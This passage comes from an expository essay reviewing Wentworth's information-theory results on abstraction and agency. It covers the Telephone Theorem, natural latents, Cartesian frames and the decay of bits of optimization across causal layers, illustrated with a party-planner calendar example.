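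Niesen and colleagues proved the general version. They let the sender and the final receiver use codes of any complexity but restricted each relay to blocks of a fixed length. An infinitely long row then preserves only the information that a code of that length can carry without error. For the calendar, no information survives, because either day can come out as the other. If the block length instead grows with the logarithm of the number of links, the row can sustain any rate below the capacity of a single channel, though slower growth is not enough for channels like the calendar.

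A row may contain both links that can carry some information without error and links that can't. *On Achievable Rates of Line Networks with Generalized Batched Network Coding* (2021) argues that the achievable rate then scales as if the row contained only the links that can't. This helps with the problem of counting layers. Hourly snapshots of a wall calendar add hundreds of links to a chain, but those links can carry information without error, so they don't affect how the rate scales.

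### Is the theorem a tautology?

Lang found the mathematics "pretty tautological". In a comment headed *Uncharitable Summary*, he reduced the theorem to two statements. The first, which he regarded as true by definition, is that remembering the posterior distribution of M₀ given Mₙ is enough to predict M₀ from Mₙ. The second is that one cannot keep losing information forever, so the posterior eventually settles down.

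This is largely right. The constraint in the proof is the posterior itself, which exists for any chain, and the proof does not express it in familiar terms. Lang thought Wentworth really wanted to replace it with quantities such as the pressure of a gas or the length of a message, and Lang saw no general way to find them. In the gas example, the conserved quantities come from the physics of collisions, and the theorem adds only that no other information lasts.

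Wentworth valued the theorem partly as a shortcut for calculation. Finding what two distant parts of a system have in common normally requires summing over every possible state of everything between them, while finding a deterministic constraint only requires solving equations. So far there is little evidence that this works in practice. In the review's appendix, Wentworth is quoted as saying that he and a colleague tried to compute such summaries for the Game of Life, a simple simulated world on a grid, and it "basically did not work". A related attempt on a neural network that generates images went well, but he had not written it up.

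The theorem also does not determine how much information survives. It holds both for a chain of perfect copyists, which conserves the entire message, and for a chain that conserves only one bit. Wentworth had once called it basically proven that distant parts of most physical systems affect each other only through a small summary. Jenner and colleagues objected that the theorems did not address the size of the summary. Wentworth agreed, and said he had been overexcited and had relied on intuitions from physics.

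In the earlier example with 16 actions, a distant goal restricted behaviour only because the outcome had very few distinguishable values. The Telephone Theorem can't guarantee that an outcome will have so few values, so the evidence has to come from the physical world, where there is plenty of it. In the interview, Wentworth gave the example of a water bottle, which contains an astronomical number of particles but whose position and orientation take only six numbers to describe.

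### One summary for every observer?

Lang also objected that the theorem keeps M₀ fixed while Mₙ moves away from it, and f summarizes the information in Mₙ about M₀. Wentworth wanted to use the theorem in the other direction, to summarize something nearby for predicting anything far away. Lang could not see how the proof justified discarding the remaining details of the nearby thing.

In a single chain, a summary of the original message M₀ that is good enough for predicting layer 10 is also good enough for predicting every later layer. Later layers depend on the message only through layer 10, so if two messages lead to the same probabilities for the states of layer 10, they also lead to the same probabilities for every later layer.

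The information that survives can depend on the direction in which the layers are drawn. Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Neighbours in different beams would need entirely different summaries of the house. Wentworth accepted this in the AXRP interview. Layers drawn outward along one beam conserve the episode, and layers along the other conserve the heart rates. He suggested that one could also do without layers and look for whole regions that share information with the house, such as the cone of air in front of an antenna. Jenner and colleagues outlined an argument that a single larger summary contains what survives in every direction, but they stressed that it was not yet a proof.

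So Lang's objection holds for the theorem as it stands. An optimizer with one target can ignore the problem, since only the paths to that target matter. But a general description of which of an agent's effects reach far may depend on where the observer is.

### Lost information that comes back

Another commenter in the same thread thought that many everyday processes don't behave like the children's game. A listener who misses a sentence can ask the speaker to repeat it a week later. Someone may have an insight, forget it, have it again and then write a book about it. The commenter argued that in such cases several layers lose the information and a later one regains it, so the information has to be recoverable, but no intermediate layer has to carry it.

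The strict definition of a layer resolves most of this, because a layer has to contain the speaker's memory as well as the listener's. When a guest forgets the address of the party and asks again, the address was in the planner's head the whole time. If it had been lost from every memory, phone and piece of paper, nobody could have recovered it. Similarly, if someone forgets an insight and reaches it again from the same facts, those facts were present in every layer in between.

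The commenter is right, though, that information can be present in a layer without being usable. Jenner and colleagues made a similar point with encryption. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, and mutual information does not distinguish the two, but a reader without the key may need an infeasible amount of computation to extract any of it. Wentworth agreed with this criticism.

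### Gradual loss and finite distances

The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many layers, but real distances are finite. In the thread, one reader observed that someone walking away from a picture loses the finest details first, then coarser and coarser ones. The reader suggested asking how far each piece of information travels, in orders of magnitude, instead of whether it lasts forever.

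Jenner and colleagues made the same complaint using the example of a turning gear. Its speed is useful to someone a few feet away, but in another galaxy noise has washed it out. Hardly anything that people care about is conserved into the far future of the universe. They concluded that most useful summaries apply at finite distances, which the theorem does not cover. Wentworth replied that he totally agreed and had been working on finite versions for a couple of months. He said he had kept his earlier proofs informal partly because he did not yet know how best to handle approximation.

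Distance and time are poor guides to where information is lost. A reader pointed out that starlight seems to cross light-years in a single hop, and that a photograph of a star can preserve the information for another century. Wentworth answered that the light still passes through an enormous number of layers, any of which could absorb or scatter it. The journey seems like one hop because each layer conserves the information almost perfectly and represents it in the same way. By contrast, the gear's speed may be undetectable on the other side of a wall, even though the distance is short.

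One way to deal with finite distances is to look for plateaus, stretches of a chain where the information about M₀ stays almost constant before it falls again. The bound on bad steps guarantees that they exist. If the original message has an entropy of 10 bits and the chain has 10,000 steps, at most 1,000 steps can lose a hundredth of a bit or more, so at least eight steps in a row must each lose less than that. This is a weak, worst-case guarantee, and plateaus can be much longer. For example, a date printed on a wall calendar stays readable for as long as the paper lasts.

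Wentworth later described a version that needs no chain, and the appendix to the review sketches it. The procedure starts with many variables and a target Y, then removes the variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss cannot exceed H(Y), so with enough variables, some removal must lose very little. Removing any other variable at that point would lose no more, so each one is nearly dispensable given the rest. For the gear, Y could be the speed of rotation and the variables could be small patches of metal. Any one patch is dispensable because the speed can be determined from the others.

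The hypothesis is that useful summaries are found at such plateaus, but the argument guarantees only that the information stops falling over some stretch of layers, which may be because none is left.

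## Actions and observations as the part that carries far

Wentworth studied long chains of layers to explain abstraction. People can think about a pencil or a traffic jam without considering its molecules, and some simplified descriptions work much better than others. He proposed that a useful abstraction of a thing is the information about it that matters far away.

He looked at several everyday cases to see what we can learn about one part of a system from a distant part. In a photo, the exact pattern of pixels in one small patch is little help in guessing a patch on the other side, though the colour of the light affects both. The exact voltages of two distant transistors on a chip are almost unrelated, since usually all that matters elsewhere is whether a voltage stands for a 0 or a 1. Someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles can choose the streets at each end almost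 independently, because the San Francisco streets affect the Los Angeles end only through a few facts, such as what time the car leaves the city.

Wentworth, in the slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, applies the idea to any Y that is far away from a thing X. A summary f(X) is good enough if

P(Y | f(X)) = P(Y | X)

for every such Y, and the best summary is the smallest one that meets this condition.

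Information that depends on several variables at once rarely travels far. Suppose the planner encodes the day of the party in messages to two friends, so that matching messages mean Saturday and different ones mean Sunday. Either message alone reveals nothing about the day, so if one is lost, the day can't be recovered. Wentworth proposed a measure of this kind of information and proved that it can only shrink as more variables become unknown. The party's address survives more easily because many people have a complete copy.

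In an early test, he simulated 1,000 random variables, each a weighted sum of some earlier ones plus its own noise, and looked at the correlations among 100 of them. With weak connections, the variables were nearly independent. With stronger connections, a pattern requiring only one shared number accounted for 98.9 percent of the correlations. This fits the idea that distant things share only a small summary, but the set-up favoured that result because each variable was a single number, which left little room to share different information with different variables.

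### The outgoing and incoming summaries

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth pointed out that anyone trying to influence distant things has to work through this summary, because no other channel reaches them. His May 2022 post therefore redefines an agent's actions as the contents of the abstract summary that flows out across its Cartesian boundary, and its observations as the contents of the summary that flows in.

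For example, the planner might type "Saturday" or "Sunday", in full or abbreviated, quickly or slowly, with the left thumb or the right. At the skin, these are 16 different outputs. Three weeks later only the day makes any difference, so the 16 outputs amount to two actions. Wentworth gave no formula for this, but a natural one is to treat two outputs a and a′ as the same action if

P(X | do(a)) = P(X | do(a′)),

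where X is the distant target.

The "do" matters because two variables can share information through a common cause without either affecting the other. A planner's shivering at a bus stop reveals something about the weather across town, but it doesn't make the town any colder. Observations don't need the "do", and the Telephone Theorem applies to them almost unchanged. The distant thing is the original message, the agent's surroundings are a late layer, and the posterior contains everything the surroundings reveal about that message.

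The redefinition removes most of the trouble with air molecules. They strike the planner's skin constantly, but predicting anything across the room requires only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. A single breath may still change the weather weeks later, but nobody could foresee how, so the probability of rain on the day of the party doesn't depend on which breath the planner takes.

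### The driver and the car

Wentworth also argued that the boundary can move without changing the agent, because layers that conserve the same information give the same summary. He regarded the agent as an abstraction, and the Cartesian boundary as the conceptual surface through which that abstraction interacts with everything else. One could even stop thinking of the boundary as a particular cut through the causal graph.

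Suppose that turning a car's steering wheel by 15 degrees turns the front tyres by one degree. If the agent's boundary is at the driver's hands, an action might be turning the steering wheel to 30 degrees. If the boundary is at the tyres, the same action is turning them to 2 degrees. Either number determines the other, so both give the same predictions about where the car will be in an hour. Observations work similarly, since the speedometer reading and the rotation of the tyres contain nearly the same information about the car's speed. The driver alone and the driver plus the car are therefore the same agent for the purpose of reaching a distant town.

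This stops being true when something between the two boundaries loses or adds information. On ice, the angle of the tyres no longer determines the path of the car, so a boundary drawn around that path would count skids among the agent's actions. A lane-keeping system that makes its own corrections has a similar effect, because the angle of the tyres then depends only partly on the driver.

In the calendar example, moving the boundary from the planner's message to the guest's error-prone copy changes the agent, because almost half of the information is lost. Moving it further, through any number of perfect copies, does not change the agent again. The boundary can move freely only along a plateau, where no more information is lost. Wentworth's caveat was less precise, saying that moving the boundary to a totally different part of the world may change which agent one is talking about.

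### Unused information and small causes

Shimi liked the new definition of actions but was less sure about observations. He wrote that defining observations as the incoming summary seems to assume that the agent already has the right concepts. A planner who reads no French learns little from a caterer's reply in French, although the reply contains everything about the menu. Shimi suggested defining observations as part of the summary, but not necessarily all of it. This seems right, because the summary limits what an agent could learn about distant things, but how much it learns depends on what it can do with the summary.

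Another objection was that physically tiny interactions can matter a great deal far away. Passing on a virus, for example, can change what happens in another city. Wentworth answered that what matters is whether an effect lasts through the layers, not its physical size. A virus lasts because it copies itself, so if each infected person infects two others, the twentieth round infects about a million people. A slammed door moves far more matter, but it usually leaves no trace by the next day.

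The virus example shows that the new definition of actions is broad. If a planner unknowingly infects a guest, the infection counts as an action because the planner has sent something into the outgoing summary. But the planner is *optimizing* the spread of the disease only if their behaviour pushes it toward particular values.

### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant had already tried to make agency depend less on where the boundary is. His *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) starts from a table in which each row is an option open to the agent, each column is a possible state of the environment, and each cell is the resulting world. Garrabrant derives versions of inputs and outputs from the table's structure rather than including them in it.

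Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, treat two rows with identical entries as the same act, and also merge identical columns. More rows and columns merge when the worlds are described in less detail. In their example, an agent either asks for chocolate or doesn't, and the environment may offer only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If each world records the exact snack, these are four different environments. If it records only the agent's enjoyment, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, they merge into two, one with chocolate and one without. The planner's 16 outputs merge into two actions for the same reason.

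Garrabrant replaces outputs with events that the agent can control. An event is controllable if the agent has one option that guarantees it and another that rules it out, whatever the environment does. This removes the need to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. He replaces inputs with what the agent's choices can depend on. An agent can observe whether it is raining if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one in the rain and the other in dry weather. This makes Shimi's distinction precise, because a French menu that cannot affect the planner's choices does not count as observed.

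Moving the boundary also has an exact meaning in this framework. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a team, then redraw the frame so that one member is the agent and the others are part of the environment. In the driver's case, the car takes the place of the other members. The driver's table and the table for driver plus car are the same after merging if the car doesn't vary on its own, or varies only in ways that don't affect the outcome, but they differ if the car might break down. This agrees with the conclusion about ice and lane-keeping.

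The main difference is that Cartesian frames contain no probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues left for later work, so control has to be certain. If a meteor might destroy the Earth before an agent is born, the agent controls nothing, although Garrabrant can still say what it would control assuming there is no meteor. A planner whose guests sometimes write down the wrong day does not control what is in their calendars. The framework also doesn't determine which details of the world to ignore, whereas Wentworth proposes keeping the details that survive over a long distance.

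### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) doubt that any such rule could make agency independent of the observer. They start from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires an arbitrary choice, and they call the four choices a reference frame.

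They illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. They also cite Nan Jiang's example of a learning program that runs on a neural network. The boundary might enclose the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Jiang proved that important quantities, including the best policy, can depend on this choice.

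These examples are compatible with Wentworth's account. A firmly held stick transmits the hand's movement to its tip, so the boundary could be at either end. But moving the boundary inside a neural network could produce a different agent on Wentworth's account too, because the early layers may discard information and the random-number generator adds some.

The other three conditions are harder to reconcile with it. Wentworth's method still needs someone to choose the variables in the causal graph and the distant target, and Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is the source of its own actions can depend on the choice of variables. They also point out that an observer can attribute to a rock the goal of rolling down a hill. Their argument is philosophical and not formally proved, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Requiring a target many layers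 away could be one such principle. It would make the position of the boundary matter less, but the observer would still have to make the other choices.

### The Lightcone Theorem

All of this relies on an abstract summary that the Telephone Theorem defines only in the limit of infinitely many layers. Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) gave an exact result for finite distances.

The theorem applies to any network in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours, such as a long corridor where each room's temperature depends directly on those of the rooms next to it. The process starts with a random set of temperatures, X₀, drawn from the network's probability distribution. Each step selects some rooms, no two of them adjacent, and redraws their temperatures from the distribution given their neighbours' current temperatures. After T steps, the temperatures still follow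 the network's distribution. The theorem states that, once X₀ is known, the final temperatures of rooms at least 2T apart (20 rooms after ten steps) are independent.

This holds because influence moves at most one room per step. No random value drawn along the way can affect both of two rooms that far apart, so anything they have in common must come from X₀. The name "lightcone" refers to the region of space and time that light from an event can reach. Wentworth wrote that a year earlier he would have expected the result to hold only approximately, and only for large T.

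One commenter found this less impressive because the theorem seemed to discard only information that could never have been relevant. Wentworth replied that the repeated redrawing also wipes out much of X₀, and that he wanted to keep only the part that survives. The theorem does not isolate that part. X₀ is as large as the set of temperatures it helps to explain, so it hardly summarizes them. Wentworth listed approximating the surviving part and representing it efficiently as unsolved problems.

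### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's more recent work uses neither layers nor repeated redrawing. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They usually picture the parts as far apart in space or time, though the mathematics does not require it. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

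- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent for anyone who knows Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to measure the temperature, which satisfies the redundancy condition. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no more information about the molecules in a distant chunk, which satisfies the mediation condition. Both conditions hold only approximately in a real gas. The two chunks can also be the same gas at different times, in which case *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the gas's average energy as a natural latent.

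Redundancy means that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, the same kind of deterministic constraint as in the Telephone Theorem. Mediation also requires that X₁ and X₂ have nothing else in common.

The central theorem is that if one latent satisfies mediation and another satisfies redundancy, the first determines the second. Once the mediating latent's value is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Each still determines the redundant latent, so the value computed from X₁ must always equal the value computed from X₂. These two values are also independent, so they can always be equal only if neither varies. The redundant latent therefore has just one possible value.

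This partly answers Shimi's worry about concepts. Suppose 30 guests each copy the day of the party directly from the planner's message, with a 10 percent error rate, and let X₁ and X₂ be the calendars of 15 guests each. Once the day is known, the two groups' errors are independent. Either group alone leaves less than 0.0002 bits of uncertainty about the day. The day is therefore very nearly a natural latent. A stranger with no concept of a party might make exactly the same predictions about the calendars. Any variable in the stranger's model that fully explains why the two groups agree must then determine the day to within 0.0004 bits, twice that uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell also proved a converse, that only natural latents are guaranteed to be contained in every model that makes the same predictions.

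The guarantee holds only if the stranger divides the calendars into the same two groups and a natural latent exists. For example, there is no exact natural latent between the planner's message and a single guest's calendar. Either day in the message can appear as the other day on the calendar, so only a constant satisfies redundancy, and a constant doesn't explain the 0.53 bits that the message and calendar share. Exact agreement about predictions also matters, because Wentworth and Lorell found that two models can make nearly the same predictions and still have very different natural latents.

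### A failed proof and its replacement

Real natural latents are nearly always approximate, so the theory depends on how errors grow. One important result about this turned out to be wrong.

The result involved a weaker version of redundancy, in which someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about Λ from X₂, and vice versa, but neither part has to determine Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent stochastic if it meets this version and deterministic if it meets the stricter one. They wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, a deterministic one exists with errors not much larger.

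*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* presented a key step in August 2025. It replaced Λ with a new variable drawn at random using only one of the two parts. The supposed theorem was that this would increase the redundancy errors by a factor of at most nine. The proof scaled all the errors down until they were tiny, then used an approximation that works when two distributions are nearly equal.

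Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood spent about twenty hours working through the argument and found a fatal flaw. The scaling shrinks the probabilities along with the differences between them, so the differences stay large relative to the probabilities and the approximation fails. They also found a counterexample in which the errors grew more than tenfold, and further examples showed that no fixed factor would work. Wentworth and Lorell put the chance of a fatal flaw in "a pretty big chunk of our theory" at over 80 percent.

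The broader claim still looked true. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood searched by computer for cases where the best deterministic latent was much worse than the best stochastic one. In the worst case they found, the deterministic latent's total error was about 1.82 times the stochastic one's. Lorell also proved a version of the failed step with a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is a symmetric relative of KL divergence.

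In August 2026 Lorell settled the original question. His *Redux* presents a proof, written with the help of language models and checked by the program Lean, that the best deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. By the end of the month, contributors had reduced the factor to 96, and another proof showed that it cannot be below 1.948. A factor of 96 is still too large to be much use in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of a hundredth of a bit, the bound guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error of at most 0.96 bits, and for a choice between two days even a constant latent does nearly as well.

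The theorem that a mediating latent determines a redundant one uses the stricter version of redundancy from the start, so it did not depend on the failed step.

### Actions as natural latents

Nobody appears to have restated actions and observations in these newer terms. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper is about translating concepts between agents and does not discuss what agents do or where their boundaries are.

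Observations could be restated fairly easily as natural latents between a distant thing and the agent's surroundings, such as the temperature that a planner's thermometer shares with the air across town. Actions are harder to restate because successful steering can hide them. Suppose the caterer cancels half the time, and the planner orders from a second caterer whenever this happens. Food always arrives, so we can't tell from the food whether the planner placed the second order. A constant then satisfies both mediation and redundancy, so the planner seems to have taken no action.

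The planner could instead toss a coin to decide whether to place the second order, regardless of whether the first caterer cancels. Food then arrives every time with the order and half the time without it, so its arrival carries 0.31 bits of information about the order. The order now counts as an action under Wentworth's 2022 definition, because it changes the probabilities of the distant outcome. But it is far from a natural latent, since someone who sees only whether food arrived would still have 0.69 bits of uncertainty about the order.

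## How steering weakens along the way

If the planner always places the second order, food is certain to arrive. Its arrival reveals nothing about the order, yet the planner has raised the chance of food from one half to one. Mutual information doesn't measure this kind of steering, but bits of optimization do. The planner has applied log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit relative to a reference distribution in which it never places the second order. In May 2022 Wentworth proved that bits of optimization cannot increase from one layer to the next.

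### The proof

Let M₀ be the optimizer's direct outputs and M₁, M₂ and so on the layers between the optimizer and its target. Write P for the actual distribution of all these variables and Q for the reference distribution. Wentworth assumed that only the optimizer differs between the two. P and Q may disagree about how likely each output is, but once the state of one layer is known, they agree about the next:

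P(mᵢ₊₁ | mᵢ) = Q(mᵢ₊₁ | mᵢ).

In the calendar example, this means that the guest miscopies one message in ten whether the planner or a coin chose the day.

The proof looks at two neighbouring layers together. The KL divergence of a pair of variables is the divergence of one of them plus the average divergence of the other given the first. Starting from the nearer layer, this gives

D(P(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) ‖ Q(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁)) = D(P(Mᵢ) ‖ Q(Mᵢ)) + 0,

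where the second term is zero because of the assumption. Starting from the farther layer gives

D(P(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) ‖ Q(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁)) = D(P(Mᵢ₊₁) ‖ Q(Mᵢ₊₁)) + L.

Here L is the average divergence between P(Mᵢ | mᵢ₊₁) and Q(Mᵢ | mᵢ₊₁), the conclusions that someone would draw about the nearer layer after seeing the farther one. A KL divergence is never negative, so L is at least zero. The left-hand sides are the same, so

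D(P(Mᵢ) ‖ Q(Mᵢ)) = D(P(Mᵢ₊₁) ‖ Q(Mᵢ₊₁)) + L ≥ D(P(Mᵢ₊₁) ‖ Q(Mᵢ₊₁)).

Applying this step by step shows that no layer can receive more bits of optimization than the optimizer put into its own outputs.

The term L is the exact loss at each step. Suppose a fair coin would have chosen the day, but the planner always says Saturday, which is one bit of optimization. Someone who reads "Saturday" in the guest's calendar would be 90 percent sure of the message in the coin's case and certain of it in the planner's. For "Sunday", the probability that the message said Saturday is 10 percent in the coin's case, and still 100 percent in the planner's. The loss is therefore

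L = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits,

and 0.53 bits reach the calendar.

The capacity of this channel is also 0.53 bits, and an identity that Jadhav (2026) proves in *Retention Profiles and KL Contraction Bounds in Finite Markov Chains* explains the match. The divergence that each input would produce in the output, averaged over the inputs that the optimizer actually uses, equals the divergence of the output as a whole plus the mutual information between input and output. In the calendar example, this average is 0.53 bits whatever the planner does, because the two days are symmetric. All of it is steering if the planner always says Saturday. If the planner tosses a coin instead, the calendar is as likely to show either day as before, and the full 0.53 bits are information about the toss. A planner who says Saturday three times in four gets 0.12 bits of steering and 0.41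 bits of information.

### The second law

Lang commented that Wentworth had re-proved an information-theoretic version of the second law of thermodynamics, which appears in the standard textbook by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas. Wentworth replied that he had assumed someone had already proved it. Cover's essay *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?* gives the proof with the same two expansions and lists versions of the theorem going back to 1959.

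The second law follows from the theorem if the reference distribution is uniform over m states and stays uniform at every layer. Then D = log₂ m − H, where H is the entropy of the actual distribution, so entropy rises as the divergence falls.

However, entropy does not always rise. Cover proved that it rises from every starting distribution only if the process leaves the uniform distribution unchanged. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so its entropy falls even though nobody is steering it. The bits of optimization still fall to zero, because the marble reaches the bottom with or without an optimizer.

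This counts against Lang's suggestion that a uniform reference might be closer to what people mean by optimization. A reference that is uniform at every layer would credit the optimizer with the bowl's effect. Lang was unsure that KL divergence from an arbitrary reference measures optimization at all, since moving a bell curve sideways can produce a large divergence without reducing the number of likely states. But moving a distribution sideways is a common form of steering. A heater that raises a room from about 15 degrees to about 21, with a standard deviation of one degree both before and after, applies 26 bits of optimization without making the temperature any more predictable.

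Lang also disliked the asymmetry of KL divergence, but it doesn't affect the theorem, since the proof still works if P and Q are swapped. Murray and Salakhutdinov (2008), in *Notes on the KL-divergence between a Markov chain and its equilibrium distribution*, likewise point out that the divergence between a process's current distribution and the one it eventually settles into never grows, in either direction.

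### The rate of loss

The theorem permits a chain that loses nothing. Strong data-processing inequalities give the minimum loss for a particular link. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) survey them in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*. Each channel has a contraction coefficient η, the largest fraction of the KL divergence between any two input distributions that can remain at its output. After n identical links, at most ηⁿ of the original divergence remains.

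For a link that flips a bit with probability p, the coefficient is

η = (1 − 2p)².

If the chance of Saturday is ½ + ε before a copy, it is ½ + (1 − 2p)ε afterwards. Close to a fair coin, the KL divergence is proportional to ε², so the copy multiplies it by η = (1 − 2p)². With one copy in ten wrong, η is 0.64. The table shows the case of the planner who always says Saturday, with a fair coin as the reference.

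| Copies | Chance of Saturday | Bits of optimization | Upper bound, 0.64ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.079 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.0083 | 0.0115 |

The first copy loses the most, preserving only 53 percent of the optimization. It starts from a known state, which is the case Jadhav studies. If the reference is uniform over n states, the share preserved in one step is 1 − H/log₂ n, where H is the entropy of the output given that starting state. The second copy preserves 60 percent of what it receives, the third preserves 62 percent, and later copies approach a limit of 64 percent. In the long run, the true figure is about 72 percent of the bound.

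Measuring the loss in bits may overstate it for the planner. After ten copies, less than one percent of the original bit is left, but the chance of Saturday is still 5.4 percentage points above one half, or 11 percent of the original 50-point advantage. The percentage points matter more if the planner cares about the average number of guests who come on the right day. Each copy multiplies the advantage by 0.8, which Polyanskiy and Wu give as the coefficient for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

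A link with finitely many states has a coefficient below one if every pair of its inputs can lead to the same output. If some pair can never be confused, the coefficient is one, and steering that relies only on the difference between those two inputs can pass without loss. Suppose a guest sometimes writes down the day before or after the correct one but never makes a larger mistake. Saturday can then be confused with Sunday but not with Tuesday. A planner who needs only two possible days can avoid loss at this link by choosing days that are far enough apart.

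Influence usually spreads along many paths at once, and Polyanskiy and Wu extend the bound to causal graphs. Each variable is assigned the coefficient η of the channel that produces it from its direct causes, then deleted independently with probability 1 − η. The fraction of the optimization that can reach a group of variables is at most the probability that an unbroken path to the group remains. If two guests copy the planner's message separately, each with a coefficient of 0.64, the bound is 1 − 0.36² = 0.87. The two calendars together actually receive 0.74 bits of the planner's one bit, compared with 0.53 for a single calendar.

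Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook *Information Theory* (2023) applies this method to John von Neumann's 1950s question of whether a machine made of unreliable parts can carry out long computations. Suppose each part has at most K inputs and flips its output with probability p. Going back one layer multiplies the number of paths by at most K and each path's contribution by (1 − 2p)². The influence of an input d layers away is therefore at most (K(1 − 2p)²)ᵈ. With three inputs per part, this influence shrinks toward zero over long distances if p is above about 0.21, however the parts are connected. Below that level, the bound no longer rules out steering over long distances, which then depends on whether the parts correct one another's errors.

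### Backward arrows

Lang thought that Wentworth's theorem needed one more assumption. In Wentworth's diagram, some arrows ran from later layers back to earlier ones. Lang considered an extreme case, a chain M₀ → M₂ → M₁ whose layers are numbered in the wrong order. The distribution of M₂ given M₁ can then differ between P and Q. Lang did not work out an example, but the calendars can serve as one. Let M₀ be the planner's message, M₂ the guest's calendar and M₁ the partner's copy of it. If the partner's calendar shows Saturday, the guest's does too with probability 0.9 in the coin's case and about 0.99 in the planner's. The bits of optimization also appear to grow, from 0.32 at M₁ to 0.53 at M₂.

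Lang proposed requiring that every variable in one layer come after every variable in the previous layer. Wentworth replied that the direction of the arrows should not matter. A series of nested layers always forms a chain, and a chain with all its arrows reversed can still describe the same joint distribution.

This is true of P and Q separately, but the proof also needs them to share the same transition probabilities, and they no longer do once the arrows are reversed. Cover makes the same point about time. A process that satisfies the theorem may look just as orderly in reverse, but its reversed transition probabilities depend on the starting distribution, so the proof does not apply to them.

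The definition of a layer provides a better answer than either of them gave. In Lang's example, the partner's calendar is not a layer between the message and the guest's calendar, because someone who has seen the partner's calendar can still learn about the guest's from the message. Suppose instead that M₁ is a genuine layer, and that the optimizer changes only how likely each output is and not how the rest of the world responds to a given output. Then

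P(m₂ | m₁) = P(m₂ | m₁, m₀),

and the right-hand side depends only on how the world responds to m₀, which is the same under P and Q. The arrows between M₁ and M₂ can then run in either direction. This reasoning breaks down if the optimizer observes the world before acting, because its outputs then also reflect the state of the world.

Another commenter pointed out that chains with arrows in mixed directions aren't always equivalent to ordinary chains. In M₀ → M₁ ← M₂, M₀ might be an invitation, M₂ the weather, and M₁ whether a picnic takes place. If the invitation went out but there was no picnic, the weather was probably bad, so knowing whether the picnic took place doesn't make the invitation and the weather independent. The inequality still holds here, but only because an invitation has no effect on the weather.

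### What would have happened otherwise

The proof works for any reference distribution, so it doesn't determine which one to use. A commenter on Wentworth's proof illustrated the result with an online game that accepts about 10,000 binary inputs per second. The player has an hour to cause something outrageous, such as every character dropping dead at once. That allows about 36 million inputs, so the commenter concluded that the player could make the event likely only if it already had a probability of at least 2⁻³⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and Wentworth agreed.

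tgbrooks, in *All of tgbrooks's Comments + Replies*, objected that this assumes a baseline of random inputs, with every sequence equally likely. A game that nobody is playing receives no keypresses at all. If "no input" is the reference, a single keypress has probability zero under Q, the divergence is infinite, and the bound rules out nothing. tgbrooks added that the uniform baseline makes the bound trivial. If each sequence of inputs has at least some probability q under the reference, then anything that a sequence is certain to cause also has a probability of at least q.

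This trivial argument is stronger than the theorem because it limits the largest probability ratio, while KL divergence is only an average. No sequence can be more than 2³⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ times as likely under P as under Q, and passing through more layers cannot increase that maximum. The player could therefore raise the probability of an event with a baseline of 2⁻⁷²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ to at most 2⁻³⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Under the theorem alone, 36 million bits would be enough to make the same event happen half the time.

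The logarithm of the largest ratio and KL divergence both belong to a family of measures called Rényi divergences. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (Vandenbroucque and Esposito, 2026) shows that members of the family with a higher order than KL divergence can contract very differently. In the calendar example, the logarithm of the largest ratio is still 0.15 bits after ten copies, while the KL divergence is 0.008 bits. The rate at which steering weakens therefore depends partly on the measure used.

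The "no input" baseline is still useful, because the theorem also applies from any later layer onward. The divergence between a planner who always places the second order and one who never does is infinite at the order itself but one bit at the food, so it is at most one bit at anything the order affects only through the food. Uncertainty along the way, such as whether the first caterer will cancel, can make the divergence finite. A game is a harder case because its software passes on keypresses almost perfectly.

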